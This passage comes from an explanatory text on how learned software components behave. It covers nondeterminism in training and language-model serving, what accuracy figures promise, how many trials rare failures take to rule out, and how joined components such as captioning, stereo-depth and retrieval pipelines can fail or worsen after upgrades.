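Training with the same seed does not always produce the same result. Cooper and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers repeatedly trained models with the same seed and data, and measures of the models' fairness still varied by up to 12.6%. In some cases one model met a US legal threshold for fairness while another violated it. Such differences can arise because PyTorch, a popular programming library, decides during training how to run the code fastest. Cooper and colleagues class this variation as non-deterministic but not stochastic.

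A company that installs one of these models still receives a fixed function, so the randomness of training does not make its outputs vary. But the test results apply only to that set of weights. If the company retrains the model, even on the same data, it gets a different function and has to repeat the tests, including those for blurred images or a new camera.

### Sampling the output

More recent measurements, from 2025 and 2026, concern language models, which can give different answers to the same request. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. It computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

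pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Lowering the temperature T makes the highest-scoring token more likely to be chosen. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a probability of 87% at T = 0.5, 64% at T = 1 and 45% at T = 2. The program then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to select a token according to these probabilities.

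Developers introduce this random variation on purpose, and it is reproducible in principle. Hydari and Iqbal point out that if the state of the random number generator, the weights, the text so far and the numerical environment are all fixed, the output is again a deterministic function.

For this kind of component, Cao and colleagues' explanation is partly right. The exponential function is never zero, so every token could be selected, and so could every unacceptable text that can be built from the vocabulary. A guarantee about every possible output would therefore fail. Developers can rule out some outputs by giving zero probability to all but the k most likely tokens, or to any token that would break a required format. They can also set the temperature to 0, which by convention means always taking the most likely token. In principle, this makes the model a fixed function, like the image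 detector.

Removing the sampling can, however, make a component worse. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran language-model agents on 500 reported software bugs. One agent fixed 31.4% of them at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. A stronger model did about as well at temperature 0 as at a low nonzero temperature.

### Other people's requests

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where its output should be the same every time. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which an open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 responses gave as "Queens, New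 York" and 8 as "New York City".

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the varying order to parallel calculations on graphics chips. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and argues that it is incomplete, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives bit-for-bit identical results.

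A server processes several users' requests together in a batch to save time, and the software splits up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. If the server received exactly the same batch again, it would return the same answers. It is deterministic if we count the whole batch as the input, but each user controls only one request.

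Such small differences can change which token is most likely when two are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once a token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the answers can become very different. Yuan and colleagues tested four models under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always taking the most likely token. For one model, accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. On a larger set of mathematics problems, it was about 1 point. With 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared on the competition problems and almost disappeared on the larger set.

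Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by making the software add numbers in the same order however many requests there are, which is called batch-invariant serving. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. The method is slower, and in a separate test 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used serving programs, have since adopted it, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the SGLang version. But *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing a reproducible answer can slow down every other request in its batch, which cut the server's output by 56% in one test. *CoRun* (2026) describes a method that controls the shape of the calculations instead and has 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant serving.

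*Vosti* (2026) proves that a serving system is deterministic, assuming a fixed model and installation. The system's answers also matched bit for bit in all 5,488 comparisons. Determinism is a precise specification, proven here for a system built around a learned model, but like local robustness it only compares outputs with one another.

Customers of commercial services usually have no such guarantee. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, had seven commercial models judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met regulatory requirements. He accessed each model through two services and sent each of the 14 model-service combinations the same 70 prompts five times a day on two days. All 14 gave varying answers to at least one prompt, and in 12 the verdict changed. Claude Opus 5.5 answered one prompt "Satisfied" once, "Not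 satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times on the same day.

Eight of the 14 combinations rejected a temperature setting of 0 and four ignored it. The remaining two both used Claude Haiku 4.5, which changed its verdict on 4 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's own service and on none through Amazon's. Suzuki has an interest in the result because his employer sells a deterministic system for such assessments, but he also tested the cause directly on his own server. When prompts arrived at the same time, an open model running batch-invariant software gave identical answers to repeats of the same prompt. Without that software, its answers varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and its verdicts on 5. The batch-invariant run took 18% longer.

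The 0.8% rate of "New York City" in the Feynman result reflects the traffic on one server during one test. It can't be read as a general probability, because nobody has a reliable probability distribution for what other customers will send next month. In Cooper and colleagues' terms, the variation is non-deterministic but not stochastic. It may also matter above temperature 0, because, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) observes, the rounding differences shift the token probabilities.

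### Updates and changing surroundings

A service can also change from one day to the next. Suzuki tested Gemini 3.8 Flash through two services on two days. Within each day, every prompt got the same verdict in all five runs. Between the two days, one verdict changed on one service and two changed on the other, although the model's name stayed the same. A customer who tested on only one day would have concluded that the verdicts were stable.

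Suzuki does not say what caused the change, and a customer could hardly find out. The provider might have updated the model, as OpenAI did between the GPT-4o versions whose answers differed in how easy they were to skim. Changing the hardware can have a similar effect. When Suzuki moved his own system to another type of graphics chip, with the same software and settings, 34 of 776 verdicts changed. He recommends recording the model's name, service, software settings and hardware, because they all affect what a test result applies to.

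A language-model agent's environment can also vary between runs. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent's work as a loop in which the model's output becomes an action, the action produces an observation, and the observation becomes part of the next input. If a customer-service agent looks up an order, the result depends on what the database contains at that moment, which the model's seed does not control. The loop also magnifies small differences. A few different tokens can change the action from looking up an order to passing the case to a human, after which the two runs have little in common. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same bug often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens.

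Developers can remove this variation from a test by recording and replaying the tools' responses, but they can't do so in live use. Some formal methods for programs that call a model avoid the problem by assuming that the same call always returns the same answer.

### Three meanings of "95% accurate"

Suppose a supplier describes the invoice reader from the previous section as 95% accurate. Let a(x) be the probability that it reads invoice x correctly in a single run, and let O(x), as before, be the probability that invoice x arrives. A customer could interpret "95% accurate" as any of three promises.

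| Promise | Condition | If a clerk resubmits a misread invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on every invoice | a(x) = 1 for every x | No invoice is ever misread |
| Correct on 95% of invoices | Σₓ O(x) · a(x) = 0.95 | The reader may make the same mistake every time |
| Correct in at least 95% of runs on each invoice | a(x) ≥ 0.95 for every x | The new reading is right at least 95% of the time |

A payment program that uses the total without checking it needs the reader to be correct on every invoice. The usual test runs each invoice in a sample through the reader once, which supports only the promise about 95% of invoices. If the reader is a frozen, deterministic model, it gets a given invoice either right every time or wrong every time, so a(x) is either 1 or 0, and the 95% depends entirely on which invoices arrive.

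The difference matters to the company's suppliers. In either case, the company will process about 50 of its 1,000 monthly invoices incorrectly. If the errors are systematic, all 50 might come from one supplier whose invoices have an unusual layout, and that supplier would be paid the wrong amount every month. If every invoice has a 5% chance of error on each run, the errors will affect different suppliers each month.

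It also determines whether repetition helps. Suppose the company reads each invoice three times and accepts any total that at least two readings agree on. If each reading is wrong with probability 0.05, independently of the others, the probability that two or more are wrong is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7%. But if the reader always fails on the same 5% of invoices, it will make the same mistakes three times and the error rate will stay at 5%. Voting can even do harm. On an invoice with only two possible readings that the reader gets right in 40% of runs, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

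Real components can fall between these extremes. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents fixed 34.4% of bugs per run on average. If every bug had had the same 34.4% chance of being fixed on each independent run, the agent would have fixed about 88% of them at least once in five runs and 0.5% all five times. If each bug's outcome had been the same on every run, both figures would have been 34.4%. The agent actually fixed 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times. It therefore failed every time on nearly half the bugs, where another attempt was unlikely to help, and had mixed results on more than a third.

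Independence also matters when a component sees slightly different inputs in quick succession. Pai examines a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A detector looks at 12 camera images, and the system confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least 6. Pai's safety target allows the system to miss a sign in at most 1 of 5,000 taxi operations. If the detector misses the sign in 10% of images, independently each time, the chance of 7 or more misses is about 1 in 20,000, well within the target. However, all 12 images show the same sign in the same light. If the detector finds nine out of ten signs in all 12 of their images and the tenth in none, it still misses the sign in 10% of images, but the system now misses one sign in ten.

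Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He argues that assuming they are is acceptable for setting the requirements but not for checking them, so testers have to use realistic sequences of images. They also have to check the target for the whole sequence, because a detector can meet the 10% limit per image and still miss far too many signs. Voting among different components has the same problem, because their failures can also coincide.

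### How many trials a small failure rate takes

Even when the trials are independent, it takes a great many of them to show that failures are rare. If a component fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials for this chance to fall to 5%:

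n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000.

All of these trials must succeed. If one fails, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim. The number of failure-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so showing that a rate is below 1 in a million would take about three million.

Small tests rule out very little. Suzuki notes that five identical answers to one prompt rule out only a chance above 45% that the answer changes on any given run. Even when none of the 70 prompts' verdicts changed within a day, verdicts could have been changing for as many as 4.2% of all such prompts. Pai calculates that it takes 26,393 independent samples to estimate a detector's error rate with at most a 0.1% chance of being off by more than 1.2 percentage points.

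What counts as a trial depends on the promise. For the promise about a share of inputs, each trial needs a new input from the distribution the component will meet in use. Thirty thousand frames from one afternoon's drive count as far fewer than 30,000 independent trials, and showing a frozen detector the same photograph 30,000 times counts as one. For the promise about repeated runs, the tester must repeat each input. It takes 59 correct answers in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that a component is right at least 95% of the time on a single invoice, and the tester would have to do this for every invoice that might arrive.

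The count also applies only to the version tested. Retraining produces a different function, so the tester has to start again. If a provider updates a model without notice, the customer may keep relying on 30,000 trials of a model that is no longer in use.

### Inputs after installation

A component's failure rate can change even if its weights, software and hardware stay the same, because the rate depends on the input distribution O, which the rest of the system helps determine. Suppose the invoice reader misreads 2% of typed invoices and 32% of handwritten ones. If 90% of invoices are typed, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, so the supplier's figure of 95% accuracy is correct. The company then installs a conventional program upstream to handle all the typed invoices, which are easy to process by rule. The invoice reader now receives only handwritten invoices and misreads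 32% of them.

In the dialogue system that Cao and colleagues studied, one component replaces the predicted purpose of a user's message with a "fallback" label if the prediction's confidence is below a threshold. If a developer raises that threshold, the learned component that chooses the next action receives this label more often, even though that component hasn't changed. An agent also influences its own inputs, since each action affects what it observes next.

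Pai therefore makes the surrounding system responsible for passing on the kinds of input the developers planned for. In contract terms, the input distribution is part of the assumption. The supplier can measure the error rate under that assumption, but whoever installs the component has to show that the assumption still holds in the new system.

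## What goes wrong when learned components are joined

An accuracy figure describes how a component performs on the inputs its testers chose. Once engineers join it to another component, it also has to cope with that component's mistakes. Suppose a detector lists the right objects for 90% of photographs, and a caption writer turns 90% of correct lists into good captions. If r is the share of incorrect lists that still lead to a good caption, the share of photographs that end up with one is

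0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × r,

which is anywhere between 81% and 91%. Separate tests of the two components do not measure r. Even the lower figure assumes that the correct lists are as easy to caption in use as they were in the test.

In practice r is often above zero, and a system built from correct parts can still fail. *Imaging-101* (2026) is a benchmark in which language-model agents write software for scientific imaging. When an agent's plan and its individual functions were both correct, 5 of 7 tasks succeeded end to end. When both were wrong, 3 of 22 still succeeded, because the agent could use the errors it saw at run time to repair its program.

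### A blender on a cake

The best-known study of this problem, *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017), examines the captioning program discussed earlier. The program has three learned components. A detector scores words from a 1,000-word vocabulary based on the photograph. A sentence generator, a statistical language model with no access to the photograph, then writes the 500 most likely sentences using those words. Finally, a ranker compares the sentences with the photograph and returns the best match.

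The program returned "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for a photograph that contained no blender. The detector had listed "blender", but with a score of only 0.57. The sentence generator had produced this implausible sentence, but placed it 108th out of 500. The ranker chose it despite the low-scoring word. Kästner and colleagues add that none of the highest-ranked sentences was particularly good, so the ranker had few good alternatives.

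In the tax program, an investigator could compare each component's output with the law. Here nobody has specified what a score of 0.57 guarantees, or how much weight the ranker should give it. All three components contributed to the bad caption, but we can't tell which one failed to meet its requirements.

Another photograph showed a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard. The detector's list wrongly included "computer", and the program wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". The researchers then corrected the list by removing "computer" and giving every remaining word a score of 1.0. This made the caption less accurate, because it now described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. According to Nushi and colleagues, the sentence generator treated a teddy bear wearing glasses as unlikely, so it added a person to wear them.

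### What repairing each component achieved

To find out how often repairs help, Nushi and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate the program's captions for 1,000 photographs. Other workers simulated a repair by correcting one component's output, for example by deleting objects that were not in the picture. The researchers then ran the remaining components on the corrected output and had workers rate the new captions. The full set of corrections cost $1,850, far less than building three better components.

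The original program produced a satisfactory caption for 57.8% of the photographs. Correcting the detector raised this to 68.0%, correcting the sentence generator to 59.3%, and correcting the ranker to 73.6%. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9%. The program's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranker.

The separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, and the joint gain was 29.1, so on average the repairs combined almost as if the components were independent. But correcting only the detector's verbs lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, and correcting only its nouns raised the share to 69.1%, more than the 68.0% from correcting both. These differences are 7 and 11 photographs in 1,000 and would be weak evidence by themselves, but the researchers also found the likely cause. Given a correct verb, the sentence generator sometimes wrote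 nonsense such as "A woman holding an office".

Correcting the ranker also had a limit. For 19.2% of photographs, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten they were shown, so no ranker could have helped. The method also requires people to read and correct what passes between components, which is easy with lists of words but impossible with the long rows of numbers that many neural networks exchange.

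### Improvements that make the system worse

In the teddy bear case, nobody had retrained the sentence generator to work with accurate lists. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, asked whether a better upstream model can harm a system even if engineers retrain everything downstream of it. Let v be the upstream model and w the downstream model, each with its own fixed test and a loss, a measure of error on that test. Engineers replace v with v′ and retrain w on the outputs of v′ to get w′. The change is a "self-defeating improvement" if

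loss(v′) < loss(v), but loss(w′) > loss(w).

Wu and colleagues explain how this can happen by splitting the downstream error into parts. Let L be the expected loss on the downstream task, and compare w with three ideal predictors:

- w₀ is the best possible predictor, free to use the original input in any way.
- w₁ is the best predictor that has to work from the output of v.
- w₂ is the best predictor that works from the output of v and that the downstream model's design allows, for example one that separates two classes with a straight line.

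The excess loss of w over the best possible predictor is then

L(w) − L(w₀) = [L(w₁) − L(w₀)] + [L(w₂) − L(w₁)] + [L(w) − L(w₂)].

The equation always holds because L(w₁) and L(w₂) cancel. No bracket can be negative, since each predictor comes from a narrower set than the one before. Wu and colleagues call the brackets the upstream error, the approximation error and the estimation error. The upstream model's own loss does not appear in the equation, so it can fall while any of the brackets grows.

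The upstream error grows when the new model discards something that the downstream task needs. Suppose v turns photographs of animals into a few numbers, and its own task is to separate cats from dogs. A new version might do this better by giving all dogs nearly the same numbers, but then no downstream model could use them to tell a poodle from a terrier. This cannot happen if the downstream model can calculate the old output from the new one, but a lower upstream loss doesn't ensure that it can.

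The approximation error grows when v's output still contains the information but the downstream model cannot use it. For example, v might map each input to a point on a plane, and w might separate two classes with a straight line. If a more accurate v places the points along a curve, no straight line will separate them well. The estimation error grows when the downstream model could represent a good solution but has too little data to find it. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a curved boundary that the model must learn from only six examples.

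### When two upstream models stop complementing each other

A system can also get worse because two upstream models no longer complement each other. Suppose that, of 100 photographs, 30 show pedestrians by day, 20 show pedestrians at night and 50 show empty roads. Detector u finds only the pedestrians at night, so it classifies 70 photographs correctly. Detector v finds only those by day, so it classifies 80 correctly. A downstream rule that reports a pedestrian whenever either detector does classifies all 100 correctly.

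An engineer now replaces u with a detector that is right about 80 photographs but finds only the daytime pedestrians that v already finds. The replacement raises u's accuracy by 10 points but lowers the system's by 20. Retraining the downstream rule can't help, because pedestrians at night and empty roads now produce the same pair of outputs.

Wu and colleagues capture this by splitting the upstream error again. Let w₁(u, v) be the best downstream predictor that works from the outputs of both models, and let vᵤ be the best possible partner for u. Then

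L(w₁(u, v)) − L(w₀) = [L(w₁(u, v)) − L(w₁(u, vᵤ))] + [L(w₁(u, vᵤ)) − L(w₀)].

The first bracket is the compatibility error, the error added by pairing u with v instead of with u's ideal partner. Replacing u changes the ideal partner, so the compatibility error can rise even if v stays the same. In the example, the original u and v were ideal partners because each found what the other missed. Calculating the risk when components miss the same things is a separate problem, discussed later.

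### Cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues built a system from parts that a self-driving car might use, to see whether self-defeating improvements occur in realistic systems. An upstream model compares images from two cameras mounted side by side and estimates the disparity of each pixel, which is how far an object shifts between the two images. Ordinary code converts the disparities into a three-dimensional cloud of points. Separate downstream models then detect cars and pedestrians.

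The researchers trained the old version of the upstream model to minimise errors in depth and the new version to minimise errors in disparity. The upstream model's own test also measured disparity error, which fell from an average of 1.28 with the old version to 1.21 with the new one. They retrained detectors of two designs for each version. The table gives average precision for three-dimensional boxes, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

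| Detector | Old upstream model | New upstream model | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four scores fell. The fourth hardly changed, but the same detector's score on a view from above fell from 50.49 to 48.29. True disparities gave by far the best results, so the detectors benefited from accurate input but were harmed by the particular way in which the new model was more accurate.

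Depth equals a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and one 40 metres away has 10. Underestimating the disparity by one pixel puts the near object about 0.3 metres too far away and the distant one more than 4 metres too far away. Training a model on depth therefore penalises the same disparity error more when the object is distant, while training on disparity does not. The new model's disparity error was about 1.2 both within and beyond 20 metres, while the old model's was 1.32 within 20 metres and about 1.1 beyond. Most cars in the test were fairly far away, so Wu and colleagues attribute the car detectors' decline to upstream error.

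The pedestrian test included only people within 20 metres, where the new model was better. But Wu and colleagues had trained the pedestrian detectors on people at all distances, and the distant ones now appeared as noisier clouds of points. They suspected that this noise made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. To test this, they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, and the new upstream model then gave better results than the old one (34.20 against 30.53 for Point-RCNN, and 46.14 against 44.10 for Frustum PointNet). The problem was therefore an approximation or estimation error, which limited what the downstream models could learn.

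A drop of about one point for cars is small, and the seven-point drop for Point-RCNN on pedestrians is better evidence. Training all the models together might have prevented both, since the upstream model would then have been trained to reduce the detectors' errors. Wu and colleagues explain that companies often can't do this because an outside supplier may own one of the models, different teams may update theirs at different intervals, and a single upstream model may serve thousands of downstream ones with conflicting requirements.

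### Joining language models

Newer systems often join several calls to a language model, or a language model and a search engine. In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever searches a collection for relevant passages, and a language model answers a question from them. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, studied the irrelevant passages that retrievers also return. They gave a model one such passage, told it not to answer unless the passage contained the answer, and measured how distracting the passage was by the probability that the model answered anyway. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results, made the highest-ranked irrelevant passages more distracting. The irrelevant passages that a good search system ranks highly are also the most likely to mislead the language model.

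These passages did harm even when the right one was also present. Across seven models, adding a highly distracting passage to the correct passage lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points. This is only half of a self-defeating improvement, because a better retriever also finds the correct passage more often. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) calculates the net effect for a model with 7 billion parameters. Ordinary retrieval gained 8.0 points on the 81.5% of questions that the model couldn't answer alone, but lost 51.2 points on the 18.5% that it could:

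0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3.0.

Adding an imperfect retriever made this system worse, but with perfect retrieval the net effect was a gain of 4.2 points.

Changing the downstream model's training data can help, as it did for the pedestrian detectors. Amiraz and colleagues trained a small model with ordinary search results, and it reached 67.6% accuracy on one set of questions. A small model they trained with the most distracting passages reached 74.5% on the same set.

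In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much joining components can reduce accuracy even if nobody introduces a fault. They split the solving of mathematics problems into stages, each a call to the same language model. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, solved 79.5% of the problems in a single call. With four stages, it solved 15.0% when each later stage saw only the message from the stage before it, and 55.5% when each also saw the original problem.

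Much of the loss came from information missing from the messages. In a three-stage version, the first stage had to list the quantities in the problem and the question. This list could include "3 years" but omit who is older than whom. When the researchers told the first stage to also keep every stated relationship, the loss from hiding the problem from later stages fell from 36.5 points to 7.0. On another set of problems, a placebo with the same layout as the problem but almost none of its words brought no improvement, so the benefit came from the information, not the longer prompt.

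Bu and colleagues also found a result similar to the teddy bear example. They built a pipeline that lost information at one known join, then let a single stage see the original problem again. All seven models they tested improved when this was the stage after the loss. When it was the stage before the loss, the upstream component had better input, but all seven models did 0.5 to 7.0 points worse than with no repair. On a second set of problems, the upstream repair made only three of the seven worse.

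The researchers tried to use the type of message and the receiving stage's instructions to predict which stages would lose performance. They fixed their predictions before running two new pipelines. Their rule disagreed with a simpler one on four predictions. It did worse than the simpler rule on three, and the fourth was void, so they recommend measuring one stage at a time. Their evidence comes from mathematics problems and models with at most 24 billion parameters, and they warn against assuming losses of the same size elsewhere.

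The format of the messages between components can affect a system's accuracy. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (Prajapati and Mohite, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model in a five-role pipeline for solving school mathematics problems. The model's accuracy was 75.0% when it answered directly, 82.0% when the roles exchanged plain text, and 45.0% when they exchanged JSON, a structured data format. Ordinary code can check structured messages more easily, but here they were less useful to the next component.

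Tracing a failure to one component has not become much easier. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes a system of eight agents in which no user-visible result can be traced to a single agent, and offers separate evidence for only three of the agents. Nushi and colleagues' method still helps where correct intermediate results exist. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents often failed at stages of a joined pipeline that they had completed reliably in isolation. The researchers inserted correct data at two points to locate the failures, and found that poor upstream tracking did not fully explain why the final stage failed.

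### Upgrades, and evidence that better parts usually help

Replacing a language model with a newer version is the usual way to improve one of these systems, but it can break answers that used to be right even when average accuracy rises. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. After an upgrade from Llama 3 to 3.1, 6.7% of the judgments that had been correct became wrong. The upgrade still improved accuracy overall, because the older model had got 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgments wrong. But a downstream component that depended on the 6.7% could perform worse.

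Other work supports the expectation that better components make better systems. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, found that improving one component while the others stay fixed often improves end-to-end performance, and they used this to choose a model for each role. In one test, the first component had to find a task in a table and the second had to solve it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right task but made mistakes solving it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the reverse. Assigning each model to the role it was good at gave perfect accuracy. In other systems, choosing models this way raised accuracy by 5% to 70% over using one model throughout.

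Chen and colleagues prove that their method finds the best assignment under certain assumptions. One is that a model which improves its own component never harms another, whatever models the other components use. Self-defeating improvements violate this assumption, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge doesn't always hold. Their software scores a component using the whole system's result as well as separate component tests.

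Whether an extra part helps can depend on how capable the model is. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to a language-model agent: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on its own work. On question answering, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1 with tools alone, and 0.177 with all five additions. Adding reflection to tools lowered this model's score but raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score from 0.369 to 0.441. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398 with every combination tested.

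Splitting up the work can also clearly help. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026), a system of several agents completed 79.4% of 90 tasks on Android phones. Merging the agents into one while keeping the system's other mechanisms lowered the completion rate by 26.1 percentage points. In the same study, the effects of removing other parts one at a time did not simply add up.

In these results, self-defeating improvements seem to be exceptions that nobody can reliably predict. An engineer can reasonably expect a better component to help, but has to test the joined system to find out whether it does.

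### What Rasa's tests leave out

Cao and colleagues examined how well the developers of Rasa, a widely used dialogue system, test the connections between its components. Rasa offers 29 components; 15 are learned and 14 follow rules written by programmers. They read the source code and listed the ways in which a learned component can affect another component. They found 43 patterns, including one in which a component selects among the actions that several others propose. Filling in the names of specific components gave 230 instances.

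Some of these interactions were hard to find. One learned component that extracts names and places from messages can use the output of a text-pattern matcher, but the documentation doesn't mention this. A developer who removed the matcher might see worse results without knowing why.

Rasa's 461 tests do well on the usual measure of thoroughness, executing 93.2% of the statements in the code that the researchers examined, but only 65 of the tests run a component together with those upstream of it. The researchers recorded which components ran together in each test and compared the result with 199 of the interaction instances, leaving out those they could not test this way. The tests covered 30 of the 199, and none of the 50 instances in which one component checks another's confidence.

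The two coverage figures are compatible because a test can execute every line of two components without connecting them. For example, a test might give the component that chooses the next action a correct, hand-written interpretation of a user's message. The test runs the component's code but does not show what happens when the upstream component supplies a wrong interpretation.

Cao and colleagues also planted 1,447 small faults in the code, and the tests caught 76.4% of them. Of the tests that join components, 44.6% caught at least three quarters of the faults they reached, compared with about a quarter of the tests of single functions. The tests missed 341 faults, of which 146 affected Rasa's three default configurations. Measuring accuracy on held-out conversations revealed only 22 of those 146.

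One case study can show that a mature product with high code coverage may leave most of its joins untested, but not how common this is. Rasa may be better tested than most, since an earlier study found that tests of Apollo, a self-driving system, covered only 21.5% of its statements. An untested interaction is also not necessarily faulty. Many of the 199 instances are simple transfers of data, and the Rasa study did not measure how often untested joins fail in use. The planted faults may also differ from programmers' real mistakes.

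### Feature interactions

Kästner and colleagues accept that learned components are hard to combine but deny that the problem is fundamentally new. Software engineers have long known the "feature interaction problem", in which components that work separately behave unexpectedly together. It became prominent in the early 1990s in telephone networks. Call forwarding sends an incoming call to another number when the line is busy, and call waiting alerts the person on the line to the new call. Each feature is easy to describe alone, but a customer who has both needs a rule for which one handles the call.

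The two WordPress add-ons described earlier have the same problem, because both respond to the characters ":]". Anyone who knew about both could solve it by always running the weather add-on first. But WordPress has many add-ons, and the number of combinations grows exponentially, so nobody can consider them all in advance.

Components are harder to specify when they act on the same physical surroundings. A heater, a ceiling fan and a motorised window may each follow a sensible rule but together blow warm air out of the house. To specify how each device affects the room's temperature, an engineer would need to know the layout of the house, how the air moves and what the other devices are doing.

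People divide such systems into parts anyway, because nobody can think about the whole at once. Kästner and colleagues conclude that "decomposition without perfect modularity is okay" as long as engineers expect interactions and prepare for them. They also note that division is a choice with machine learning, because a single network can learn to write captions or steer a car directly from images. Designers split the task mainly to reuse existing models or to build in what they know about the problem.

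The comparison with ordinary software makes a persuasive case for using similar methods, but gives less reason to expect similar results. Once somebody notices the conflict between the weather tag and the smiling face, one rule settles it for every blog post, but nobody can write a comparable rule for teddy bears with glasses.

### Isolation and default resolution

One method Kästner and colleagues recommend is isolation, which restricts how components can affect one another. Android, for example, stops apps from reading one another's files and lets them exchange messages only through channels the operating system controls. Isolation can rule out whole classes of interference without a specification of what each app should do.

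Learned components are usually isolated already, since they cannot alter one another's weights and exchange only limited kinds of data. This isolation did not prevent the caption about the blender, because the wrong word reached the sentence generator through the channel meant to carry words. Closing that channel would have removed the input the generator needed to write any caption.

Where components have to interact, designers can decide in advance how to resolve their conflicts. In a self-driving car, the cruise control, the emergency brake and the map may each propose a speed. The car can always choose the lowest:

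s = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).

If m is the highest safe speed at that moment, and at least one component proposes m or less, then s is at most m. This guarantee holds even though nobody knows which component is right or has a full specification for any of them.

The guarantee fails if all the components propose too high a speed, for instance because none of them detected an obstacle. It also doesn't protect against false alarms. If each of five components wrongly proposes stopping in 1% of situations, independently of the others, the car will stop unnecessarily in 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, of situations. The lowest speed is not always safe, because an unnecessary stop on a motorway can cause a crash.

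The method also requires people to know which direction is safer, and captions have no counterpart to the lowest speed. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the captioning program's ranker is a learned way of resolving conflicts. It might learn, for example, to give lower ranks to sentences that mention a person, because the sentence generator often mentions people who aren't in the image. But such a ranker depends on the generator's current mistakes. If engineers correct them, it may keep ranking accurate sentences too low until someone retrains it.

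### Fallback on low confidence

Systems can also avoid acting on predictions that the model scores as doubtful. Rasa's fallback component, described earlier, does this with ordinary rules. It assigns a fallback label when the highest score is too low or the two highest scores are too close together, and the chatbot can then take a default action. This code can guarantee that the system never acts on a score below the threshold.

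Whether that prevents mistakes depends on how well the scores track correctness. In the captioning program, discarding every word with a score below 0.6 would have removed "blender", which scored 0.57. But in the photograph of the teddy bear, no threshold would remove "computer" and keep "glasses", because the detector gave 0.91 to "computer", which was absent, and 0.63 to "glasses", which were present.

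A fallback also changes what downstream components receive, as with Rasa's label, so it creates a new interaction that needs testing. Rasa's own tests covered no interactions of this kind.

### Integration tests

An integration test runs several components together and checks the result. Kästner and colleagues suggest that every component should come with tests that must pass whatever else is installed. The weather add-on could come with a test that takes a short blog post containing a weather tag and checks that a forecast appears. The test would fail if someone installed the smiley add-on and ran it first, even if whoever wrote the test had never heard of that add-on.

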